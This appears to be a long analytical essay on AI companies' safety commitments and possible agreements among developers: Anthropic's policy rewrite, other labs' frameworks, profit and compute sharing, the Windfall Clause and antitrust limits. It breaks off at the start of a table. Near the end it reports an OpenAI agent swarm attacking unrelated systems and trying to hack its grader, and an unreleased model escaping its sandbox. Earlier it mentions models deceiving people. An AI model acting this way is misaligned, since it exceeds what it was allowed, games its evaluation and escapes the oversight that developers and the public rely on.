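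The claim that the promise had always depended on rivals is harder to accept. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic had warned in the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. METR's original proposal for such policies, which he helped to develop, also suggested an escape clause for a company whose rivals were rushing ahead. But a company using METR's clause would have had to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic rewrote the policy instead of announcing this. Karnofsky doubts that an announcement would have alarmed anyone, because the company could not have proved that the danger was high.

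### A promise for a company that is far ahead

An appendix to the new policy retains some of the old promise, on conditions that concern Anthropic's competitors. These conditions apply to a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that doubles the pace of AI progress.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to match it, the company will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control. This obligation ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could feasibly adopt too, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but won't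 necessarily delay.

The promise to slow down when far ahead makes sense because a developer with a wide lead loses little by waiting, even though leaders are usually expected to be the reluctant ones. In the two-lab model, when the leader's loss from the delay fell from 10 to 5, it was willing to sign even after the result was known. Anthropic no longer promises to wait in a close race against careless rivals, where it would lose the most by waiting. It says that it would still strongly consider a pause in other cases.

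These conditions are also hard to check. Karnofsky notes that Anthropic often can't tell how good its competitors' safeguards are, or how capable their internal-only models are. He describes the appendix as a way to signal intentions and expects it to do little good or harm as written.

Anthropic revised its definition of automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July version, a model has not crossed the threshold if AI is greatly speeding up research but other obstacles are slowing it down just as much, so that overall progress stays steady. Anthropic says it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Bad drafting seems a fair explanation for the revisions, but the company has been deciding what the threshold means while its own models get closer to it.

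### Did Anthropic break its word?

In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one person recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance and that outsiders should hold it accountable. Another had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the if-then structure. They said the removal broke a meaningful promise on which people had based career decisions.

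Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression of a binding promise. He replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom, and that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change a great deal. A defender of the old policy argued that its text clearly stated when the company would pause, and that the whole plan depended on governments turning such policies into law, which now looked very unlikely. A critic answered that a company that can change a commitment at any time has not committed to anything. Karnofsky thinks "anytime" is unfair because the revision took him a year.

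The argument about careers matters most for early agreements. Suppose someone took a job at Anthropic in 2023 because of the promise to pause. The company would have benefited at once, while the employee would have received a promise about a later date and no way to enforce it. This reverses the front-loading described earlier, in which insurers collect extra money at the start from customers who might later leave, because here the people relying on the promise gave something up first.

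Several people had predicted the outcome. Gallagher recalls Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht writing in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a review posted before version 3, argued that the policy did not strictly require a pause and that the company would probably not pause in practice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI companies, asked people to notice that he had been right to call the policy empty. A reader of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied by asking where he had said so in advance.

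Another critic thought that if commercial pressure was forcing Anthropic to abandon a safeguard, the company should say so as loudly as possible and campaign for everyone to stop. That September, Anthropic's chief executive did call for the whole industry to slow down.

### OpenAI, Google and xAI

Under its 2023 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated models from "low" to "critical" in four areas of risk. It could release a model only if the model's rating was "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place, and could continue developing it only if the rating was "high" or lower.

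In 2025 OpenAI added a clause that allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI is at least candid in making its promise depend on its rivals, because one company's caution may achieve little once a careless rival has released a system with the same ability. But if every developer had such a clause, the least careful one could free all the others from their promises.

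A dispute over the wording of OpenAI's framework followed the February 2026 release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company rated "high" for cyber ability. According to Gallagher, that rating should have triggered safeguards against the model misbehaving, and OpenAI acknowledged deep in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. OpenAI said that the framework was "ambiguous" and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Two independent writers, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, read the framework and did not find it ambiguous.

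OpenAI may have meant what it says it meant, but on that reading the promise is weak, because it applies only when a model has an ability that the company can't reliably measure. No outside body had the authority to interpret the promise before the release, so OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, decided what it meant.

OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to delay parts of Astra's development and release is the best evidence that if-then commitments can affect what developers do. Karnofsky had written six months earlier that no leading company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this. OpenAI delayed only parts of the work, so he may still be right about long pauses, but the policy evidently had some effect on a valuable product.

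Google DeepMind's commitment was looser from the start, which made it difficult to break. Its 2024 Frontier Safety Framework listed dangerous capability levels but did not specify which safeguards each would require. If a model reached one of these levels before the safeguards were ready, Google would pause development or deployment "or implement additional protocols".

The dispute about Google was over what counts as a new model. On February 12, 2026, Google released an improved "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had run additional ones. A week after the release, it launched Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested to Gallagher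 that users had been running a new model all along. Google may have run the additional evaluations, but nobody outside the company could check because it hadn't published them.

xAI wrote the clearest threshold of any of these companies. It would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. A week after publishing this rule, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. A precise number made the breach easy to see but didn't prevent it. It may also have encouraged xAI to aim for a score just under the limit, which is a poor substitute for making an honest model.

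### How much a few companies can show

The four companies are in the same industry, and their policies are not independent of one another. Karnofsky helped develop if-then commitments with METR, advised companies to adopt them, and then rewrote Anthropic's version. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first, so a flaw in the original design could easily appear in all of them.

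There is also no comparison group, so nobody knows whether Anthropic would have built the same protections in 2025 without a policy, or what a company would have promised if it had waited for the results before committing to anything. The record probably also misses more kept commitments than broken ones. Outsiders can find out when a company releases a model in spite of its own rule, but they may never hear about it if the company quietly holds one back for a month.

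The biggest limitation is that none of these companies was exchanging promises with another. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, no rival withdrew anything in return. A lab that broke an agreement with another lab would lose the other's restraint at later thresholds, and perhaps a deposit too, so a real agreement might hold better than these policies did. But companies might agree to much less if they knew that somebody could hold them to it. Gallagher reports that when California began requiring developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, Anthropic wrote a separate, much thinner document to comply and left its detailed commitments in the voluntary policy.

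### Promising after the fact

Some safety advocates have proposed "retroactive if-then commitments" for cases where developers made no promise in time. Companies would work out what they would have promised a few years ago and do it now. In 2020, for instance, a sensible developer might have agreed to stop if an AI system deceived people or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done such things, or come close. The advocates therefore argue that companies should pause, at least until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and the companies have put them in place. They would count borderline cases too, because they think companies should stop when a system looks as if it might be dangerous.

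The proposal is a useful check on shifting standards. People get used to each new ability, and a company that writes a threshold today knows which of its products would cross it. Early promises are fair because companies make them without knowing this, and thinking back to 2020 recovers some of that ignorance.

An imaginary promise can't bind anyone, though. Nobody wrote it down, so each company can decide what it would have promised, and a company that is ahead will settle on a high threshold and a generous escape clause. People couldn't agree on what Anthropic's 2023 policy required, even though it was written down. Nobody gave up anything in return for the imaginary promise either, or put down a deposit that a third party could now keep. If A would lose 4 by delaying today, it still loses 4 after working out what it would have agreed to in 2020. Like Rawls's and Harsanyi's thought experiments,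 the exercise can show that a company ought to wait without giving a selfish company any reason to do so.

Old commitments can also be mistaken. Anthropic's 2023 commitment would have required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that passed half of its self-replication tasks, but a year later the company decided that those abilities did not call for them. A company that reconstructs its past commitments must either restore such mistakes or correct them using what it knows now, and once it starts making corrections, it can use them to remove any commitment that has become burdensome. It would do better to sign a written commitment about the next threshold while it still doesn't know which company will reach it first.

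## Could developers agree to share compute or gains while the winner is unknown?

Under a deal to share computing power or profits, whichever developer wins gives something of value to one that loses. Of the agreements developers might make, this is the most like insurance, so the case for signing it early should be the strongest. One indication of how strong is Forethought's model of two great powers, in which the winner ends up with 10,000 units of future resources and the loser with 1.

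With logarithmic utility, a power with a probability p of winning values its gamble as much as a guaranteed 10^(4p) units, and its rival values its own gamble as much as 10^(4(1 − p)). If a deal divides 10,000 units between them, the gain from signing is whatever remains after each has received its minimum:

10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

The last column of the table shows the gain if both powers have square-root utility instead, as in the example of the two developers who will get 100 and 25.

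| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the rival would accept | Gain from a deal | Gain with square-root utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 4,900 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 1,763 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 | 930 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 193 |

With logarithmic utility, a test result that raised one developer's chance of winning from 50% to 90% would remove about two-fifths of the gain from sharing, which leaves plenty to bargain over. The gain nearly disappears only when one side is almost certain to win. With square-root utility, the gain is smaller to begin with, and the same result would remove almost two-thirds of it.

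### Why waiting shrinks the gain

Forethought argues that both powers should expect the gain to shrink if they wait, whatever the odds are today. Neither can expect the leader's chance, p, to drift in a particular direction. If everyone thought that next month's tests would raise it from 80% to 85%, they should put it at 85% already. The formula for the gain is also concave (its graph bends downward), so a move away from even odds reduces the gain by more than an equal move toward them increases it.

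Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning, which makes the gain about 8,409 units, and news is equally likely to raise that chance to 90% or lower it to 70%. The gain will then fall to 6,016 units at 90% or rise to 9,353 at 70%, for an average of about 7,685. The two powers could gain more by waiting for the news, but they lose 724 units on average.

The leader may want to wait anyway. If the two split the gain equally no matter when they sign, signing today gives the leader 5,789 units and its rival 4,211. If they sign after the news, the leader gets either 6,989 or 5,308. The leader dislikes risk but still values that prospect as much as a guaranteed 6,091, so it does better by waiting. The rival values waiting at only 3,759, so it would rather sign today.

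The rival can solve this with a side payment. If it offers the leader 6,150 units today and keeps 3,850, both do better than by waiting. Forethought appeals to the Coase theorem, the idea that parties who can bargain freely will find a deal that benefits them all.

But in this example, the two sides' minimums add up to 9,849 units, which leaves only 151 to reward an early agreement. If either side misjudged the other's minimum by a few percent, both could easily end up waiting.

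### How well the model fits AI companies

Much of the gain comes from assuming that the loser ends up with almost nothing. Google, for example, would still have its search business if it lost the AI race. If the loser kept 1,000 units instead of 1, each party would value an even gamble at about 3,162, and their combined gain from sharing the total of 11,000 would be about 4,675, less than half the original gain.

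Overconfidence is less of an obstacle to agreement when the prize is this lopsided. Two powers with logarithmic utility can agree on an equal split even when each is 92% sure it will win, but with square-root utility they can't if both put their chances above about 70%.

The model also assumes that racing destroys nothing. If it destroyed a fifth of the prize, the winner would get 8,000 units. Even a leader certain of winning would then accept any share above 8,000, leaving almost 2,000 units to divide. Forethought's conclusion that these deals must come early or never therefore depends on a race that destroys nothing, but people who worry about AI safety generally expect a race to destroy value.

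Control over the most capable AI system is also harder to divide than profits, which developers can split in any proportion. A founder who wants to decide how the technology develops might not accept money instead.

Once the winner is known, it has to hand over what it promised. Forethought suggests that great powers could grow at the same pace and retaliate against small breaches, put AI systems in charge of punishing violations, or jointly build an enforcer stronger than any of them. The last two would need technology that nobody has tested for this purpose.

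Forethought also considers a deal covering only the next 20 years or so, with a promise to renegotiate. But by then the stronger side could demand better terms, and both might race to be the stronger side.

Companies can take each other to court, but a court may not enforce a contract to share future gains. Forethought notes that in most common-law countries, people generally can't sign away income from a contract that does not exist yet.

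### Exchanging shares

Company shares already exist, so two developers could exchange some of theirs before either knows who will win. The loser would then own part of the winner, and nobody would have to decide that the race was over or send a payment.

Under Forethought's assumptions, both sides benefit greatly from exchanging even a small share of their gains. If each side gives the other 1% of whatever it ends up with, the winner has about 9,900 units and the loser about 101. If each side is equally likely to win, both value that gamble as much as a guaranteed 1,000 units, ten times what it was worth without a deal. Exchanging 10% raises the value to about 3,000, compared with 5,000 for an equal split. With square-root utility, a 1% exchange raises the value only from 2,550 to 3,000.

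A small exchange is also easier to enforce, because a winner has much less reason to resist giving up 1% of its company than half of it.

Investors who already own stakes in several developers don't need such an exchange. If A delays a product and its customers go to B, an investor with equal stakes in both loses little and still benefits from the lower risk. These investors might therefore support a delay even after a test has shown which company is ahead, when the leading company's managers would refuse.

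Other owners have most of their wealth in one company. Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, owns 26%, according to the Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. The foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion in September, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring. Microsoft has other businesses, but the foundation would presumably lose most of its money if OpenAI failed, so it has a reason to want insurance, as many founders and employees do.

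### Households that want insurance

Most people own no part of a private AI company and may lose income to AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a household whose share of total consumption halves if AI suddenly becomes far more productive. Total consumption rises by half in that event, so the household's consumption falls by a quarter.

The household can buy public AI stocks, which do well if this happens, but it can't buy founders' stakes or shares in companies that have yet to go public, so it can only partly insure itself. When the chance of such an event is 1% per period, the household's demand for insurance raises the price-to-dividend ratio of AI stocks to roughly twice that of other stocks.

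This kind of insurance requires a market but no agreement among developers. Households still do better to buy early, because the stocks become more expensive as the event becomes more likely. Chen's other remedy, government transfers, can come after the event. If AI makes the economy grow explosively, even a wasteful system of transfers could leave households better off. A government also doesn't need the winners' consent to tax them.

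Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write the whole paper except the preface, where he points out a mistake in one of the results. According to that result, a household without insurance might rationally want to block AI development even when AI would benefit society as a whole. This holds only if the model excludes the possibility of human extinction.

### The Windfall Clause

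Developers could also promise to share their gains with the public. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies commit to donating part of any extremely large profits, and that they make this commitment before any of them has a serious prospect of earning that much. The rate would depend on the size of a company's profits relative to world economic output.

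| Profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In the paper's example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, and owes about $488 billion a year. If a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of reaching that point and discounted future costs at 10% a year, the promise would cost it about $649 million. That is roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.

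Signing early makes a promise to share gains cheap, because the company will probably never have to pay. The promise doesn't insure the company against losing the race, since it gets nothing back if it loses. Signing early also makes the promise easier to defend in American courts, which judge directors by what they knew when they made a decision. In 2005, for example, Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg share options that eventually earned him more than $5 billion. That would have been an absurd payment for a company then worth about $100 million, but the options were reasonable when the board granted them.

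The clause is cheap to sign because a company is unlikely ever to owe money under it, but honoring it could be very expensive. A company that owed $488 billion a year could afford to spend a great deal to avoid paying, and O'Keefe and colleagues worried about contractual loopholes and creative accounting.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, found that a clause requiring the winner to give away much of the prize could provide some insurance to the losers if they value the causes that receive the money. They added the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which developers sacrifice safety to win a race. Losing matters less under the clause, so developers sacrifice less safety. The clause takes effect only if every competitor joins, so that no one can benefit without signing.

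In this model, developers often find it easier to agree on a clause after they learn who is ahead. Suppose the leader's advantage is so narrow that it would accept a 40% risk of disaster to win, and it values a donated dollar at 60 cents. If the leader promises to donate about 53% of the prize, it no longer has a reason to sacrifice safety. Its expected payoff rises from 60% of the prize's value to 79%, so it would sign. Before the developers know how close the race is, they would have to pledge the whole prize to be sure of full safety.

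The result differs from Forethought's because an unsafe race can destroy the prize. Bova and colleagues did find that early clauses were easier to agree on in some of the most dangerous races, where developers care most about beating one another. They also advised against waiting in general, because clauses take time to negotiate and safety research may need the money early.

They also argued that a developer that signed early would rarely want to withdraw after learning its position, but their formulas imply that a leader often would. In their main example, with donated money again worth 60% as much as money kept, two developers can both gain by pledging the whole prize. But once the leader knows its position, it prefers that pledge to no clause only if it would otherwise run at least a 40% risk of disaster. About 72% of the time it would run a smaller risk, usually because its lead would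 be wide enough to make it completely safe without a clause.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

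Under this promise the loser helps the winner, which is the reverse of an insurance deal. The leader could be more careful without OpenAI close behind it, and would need little persuading to agree. OpenAI would be more reluctant, because it would have to judge a competitor worthy of its help and then abandon its own attempt.

OpenAI left the details to "case-by-case agreements", so developers would start bargaining over them only after everyone knew who was ahead. Under the insurance argument, that is when bargaining should be hardest.

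It is unclear whether OpenAI's promise to assist a rival still stands. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which set the terms for OpenAI's restructuring, requires the new company to publish the Charter as the principles it will use. But in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) omitted the promise and said only that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts".

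Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside, but the Charter was still on the company's website in August. In September, Not For Private Gain called on OpenAI to confirm whether it was still committed to stepping aside and to describe how it had prepared to do so.

A trigger based on AGI is awkward even between business partners. For years, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI included a clause that would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if anyone achieved AGI. Willison (2026), a programmer who traced the wording over time, found that the clause appeared to end in April 2026 without ever taking effect.

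### What a compute-sharing contract would say

In an ordinary lease of computing capacity, a customer pays an agreed price to use chips for an agreed period, regardless of which company ends up with the best AI model. A compute-sharing contract would instead require the winning developer to give capacity to the losing one. The developers could use a lease to deliver it, but when they signed the contract, neither would know which of them would be the supplier.

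The contract would need a more precise trigger than AGI. For example, it could apply once an outside evaluator finds that one developer's model can complete tasks twice as long as any rival's model can. The parties would have to agree in advance on the tasks and the computing power allowed for each attempt, since either could change the result.

They would also have to define the amount precisely. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of its compute to safety work over the next four years. Stein-Perlman, who studies AI companies' commitments, pointed out that this covered only the compute the company had "secured to date". Because AI companies' computing power was growing so quickly, he thought the pledge might amount to quite little by 2027.

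To see how much the wording matters, suppose a company starts with 100 units of computing capacity and doubles it each year. Over four years, it can use 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 units.

| Meaning of "20%" | Units for safety over four years | Share of the company's total |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of each year's capacity | 300 | 20% |
| 20 units every year | 80 | 5.3% |
| 20 units spread over the four years | 20 | 1.3% |

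In August 2026, OpenAI promised in *Pacing our model development* to put "engineering work, time, and computing resources" into meeting higher safety and security standards. That wording gives no amounts, so nobody could check by measurement whether the promise was kept.

Priority access to chips matters almost as much as the number of chips. A thousand chips that the lender can take back whenever it gets busy are much less useful than a thousand reserved ones, especially for a training run that lasts for weeks. The contract should specify which company has to wait when both want the same chips, and whether the lender can substitute older chips.

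If the purpose is safety, the contract must also limit how the borrower uses the compute, which is difficult because compute is easy to move between projects. Suppose B already uses 10 units for safety research and receives another 10 from A for the same work. B could move its own 10 to building a more capable model, and A's help would have made the race closer. To prevent this, B would have to promise to keep using its own 10 units for safety and add A's 10 to them.

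A cloud provider could measure how many chips the borrower used and for how long, but couldn't tell whether the work was really about safety. An embedded evaluator could examine the projects to check. B might still hesitate to run sensitive research on a rival's machines, so A might have to pay a neutral provider instead.

### The antitrust problem

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bars competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as those to fix prices. They judge most others under the rule of reason, by weighing whether an agreement harms competition more than it promotes it.

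Companies that promise to delay a dangerous model can at least try to defend the promise on safety grounds. An agreement to share winnings best fits the insurance argument, but it could be one of the hardest to defend in court because it weakens each company's incentive to win, and competition depends on that incentive. A company that adopts a windfall clause by itself avoids much of this problem because it makes no agreement with a competitor.

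In June 2026, Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had suggested. In September, Amodei wrote that companies would need a narrow waiver for some safety discussions. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

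On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of their products. The plaintiffs seek triple damages and a court order. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that their complaint relies almost entirely on executives' public statements and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The complaint cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. The alleged victims include paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

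The case puts developers in an awkward position because discussing an agreement openly gives plaintiffs evidence against them, but keeping the discussion secret makes them look as though they have something to hide.

Several people have tried to change or clarify antitrust law. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, supported a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an attempt to pass an exemption as part of a defense bill.

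AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business, a moat is whatever protects an established company from new competitors.

Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

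Most of the antitrust specialists surveyed in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. One noted that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that harm competition. Another doubted that courts could weigh safety against competition at all, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in the National Society of Professional Engineers case. The engineers had defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would endanger the public, and the court rejected that argument.

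Several of the experts suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a proposed agreement. Companies request these letters before they act, so they suit early agreements well. But a letter would not stop consumers from suing. Miller is more optimistic, and argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can already do more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

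### How uncertain is the lead?

Three companies have had some claim to the lead within a year. Dev Newsletter's *State of OpenAI 2026* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 after only weeks of work, as a "Code Red" response to Google's Gemini 3. Anthropic's Mythos Preview later did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in AISI's simulated network attack, and in August OpenAI announced that Astra was a large advance in cyber abilities. In November 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and an OpenAI model second, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

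In Forethought's model, three developers with equal chances of winning would each accept as little as 22 units, and a deal would create a gain of about 9,935 units. If one had a 60% chance and the others 20% each, the gain would still be about 9,736. On Forethought's assumptions, recent rankings are therefore no obstacle to a deal, although leading a ranking for a few months is very different from winning the whole prize.

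Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but these are still some months behind the leading American models. They also have less computing power. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. But computing power alone doesn't determine who leads, since SpaceX had neither of the top two models in Artificial Analysis's ranking.

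In Forethought's model, a developer with only a 5% chance of winning would accept less than 2 units. The other developers would therefore have to give up little to include the Chinese companies, if anyone could enforce the deal across borders. Open-weight models also lower the stakes of the race. If customers can download an almost equally good model for free, the winner earns less, and developers have less reason to insure against losing.

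Public rankings leave out models that companies have not released. Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28, while Astra was still awaiting release. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published figures on how well their models predict text, which gives each a better idea of the other's position. But neither can see how the other's next model is doing. If one company suddenly offered to exchange shares on equal terms, the other would wonder whether the first company's latest training run had gone badly.

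## When does waiting for evidence produce a better agreement?

Amodei thinks the idea of pausing AI development "made little sense" in 2023, when people were already calling for it. He questions what developers would have done with the extra time, since the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying those models to make later ones safe to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

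In the two-lab model, this means each lab's benefit from a delay, b, depends on what researchers can learn during it. If researchers would have learned nothing from a delay in 2023, the labs were right to refuse it.

That is a good argument against slowing down in 2023, but a weaker one against signing a commitment then. An if-then commitment requires little of developers until a model crosses the threshold, so they could have signed in 2023 and slowed down now. To justify waiting to sign, one would also have to show that a promise written in 2023 would have been a bad one.

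### Promises about the wrong things

A threshold written before anyone has seen the dangerous ability is a guess about what that ability will look like, so it can easily be a bad promise. Anthropic guessed wrong about self-replication in 2023 and corrected the rule a year later, which it could do because the policy was its own. If the rule had been part of a contract with a rival, Anthropic would have needed the rival's consent to correct it, and a rival that benefited from the mistake could have demanded something in return.

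Companies might also sign before they understand what they are giving up. Forethought considers this the main objection to early deals and compares it to the reason children can't take on debt or sign long-term employment contracts. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little money, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

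Regret alone doesn't show that a deal was a mistake. People whose houses never burn down could regret every insurance premium they paid, and a developer that wins the race will regret promising to share the prize. Forethought worries about people who later realise that their reasoning was poor even given what they knew at the time. These cases are hard to tell apart, because a winner who merely regrets the deal will also claim that its reasoning was poor.

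### Where the danger begins

Even parties that understand the stakes may fail to cooperate if they don't know how much caution is enough. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). Each person in a group of ten could contribute up to 20 poker chips to a common pool. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each member 5 cents. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Members could first propose a target and pledge contributions, but the pledges weren't binding.

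An equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. If the other nine members contributed their shares, the tenth could avoid losing €15 by spending €6, so it paid to keep the pledge.

In another version, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, so each extra chip in that range lowered the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction was worth 15 cents to the buyer, and the usual 5 cents brought the chip's value to 20 cents. Nobody had a selfish reason to pay €1 for a chip, although each one was worth €2 to the whole group.

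Most groups avoided the disaster when they knew the threshold. Uncertainty about the loss, which could be anywhere between €10 and €20, made little difference. When they didn't know the threshold, cooperation collapsed. The groups still agreed on collective targets but contributed far too little to be safe.

Better evidence helps only if it is precise enough. With these payoffs, an expensive chip is worth its price to a selfish buyer when the range of possible thresholds is less than about 16 chips wide. The chip is worth €1.55 to its buyer if the range is 10 chips wide, but only €0.80 if it is 20 chips wide. In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range and found that people behaved very differently above and below such a cutoff.

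For AI, the equivalent of the 150 chips is the point at which a model becomes too capable for its developers to control. Nobody knows where that point is, or whether there is a sharp line. An evaluation that located it could do more for cooperation than one that doubled the estimate of the damage. But developers that wait for slightly better evidence may gain nothing from it. If the range of possible thresholds shrinks from 100 chips to 50, the value of a chip to its buyer rises from 20 cents to 35, but the chip still costs €1.

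These groups had no way to enforce a pledge. With a binding contract, all ten members could have agreed to buy 20 chips each. Each would have spent €11, received €10 back, and been certain to avoid the €15 loss, wherever the threshold was. The experiment is therefore a strong argument for waiting when promises are voluntary, but a much weaker one when someone can enforce them.

### How large the danger is

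Researchers who study climate treaties distinguish uncertainty about who will benefit from uncertainty about how much everyone will benefit. In Na and Shin's 1998 model, countries agree more easily when they don't know who will benefit most. Finus and Pintassilgo (2013) found that when countries are unsure of the size of a benefit they all share, they do better to learn it before deciding how much to cut emissions.

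Charles Kolstad's *Systematic Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (2007) offers less support for learning first. He found that learning about a shared benefit can make a treaty larger or smaller, depending on the model's parameters.

An example with six labs shows how good information could do harm. Suppose a lab loses 10 by delaying its next model, and each delay is worth b to every one of the six. Some of the labs form a group, which delays only if its members gain from delaying together. If b is 6, a group of two is enough, since each member gains 12 from the two delays and loses 10. If b is 3, the group needs four members. No larger group will last in either case, because a member that isn't needed can leave and benefit from the others' delays without delaying its own model.

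| What the labs know when they form the group | Labs that delay | Total gain for all six labs |
|---|---|---|
| b is 3 | 4 | 32 |
| b is 6 | 2 | 52 |
| b is equally likely to be 3 or 6 | 3 | 51 on average |

If the labs learn b before signing, their total gain averages 42, which is 9 less than if they sign without knowing it. When they learn that delays are very valuable, two labs can carry out the agreement alone, and the rest drop out even though their delays would then be worth the most.

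This result depends on the rather rigid assumptions that labs either delay fully or not at all and that they can't pay one another. In Finus and Pintassilgo's model, countries can choose how much to cut emissions, so they can use what they learn to cut more when cuts are worth more. AI developers could probably adjust the length of a delay too. Still, waiting to learn about the danger doesn't always produce a better agreement, even in theory.

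### The agreements of 2026

Amodei gives two reasons for his September 2026 call for developers to slow down. The first is that AI had been improving drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By his account, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the program grading its work.

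Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also thinks other developers should behave as if the incident had happened to them, since several, including Anthropic, had experienced milder ones.

OpenAI had already begun to slow down by itself. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on August 18 that the company had paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it. By September 16, Altman and Elon Musk had joined Amodei in saying that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News, and three documents followed.

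| Document | Who agreed to it | What it asks for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
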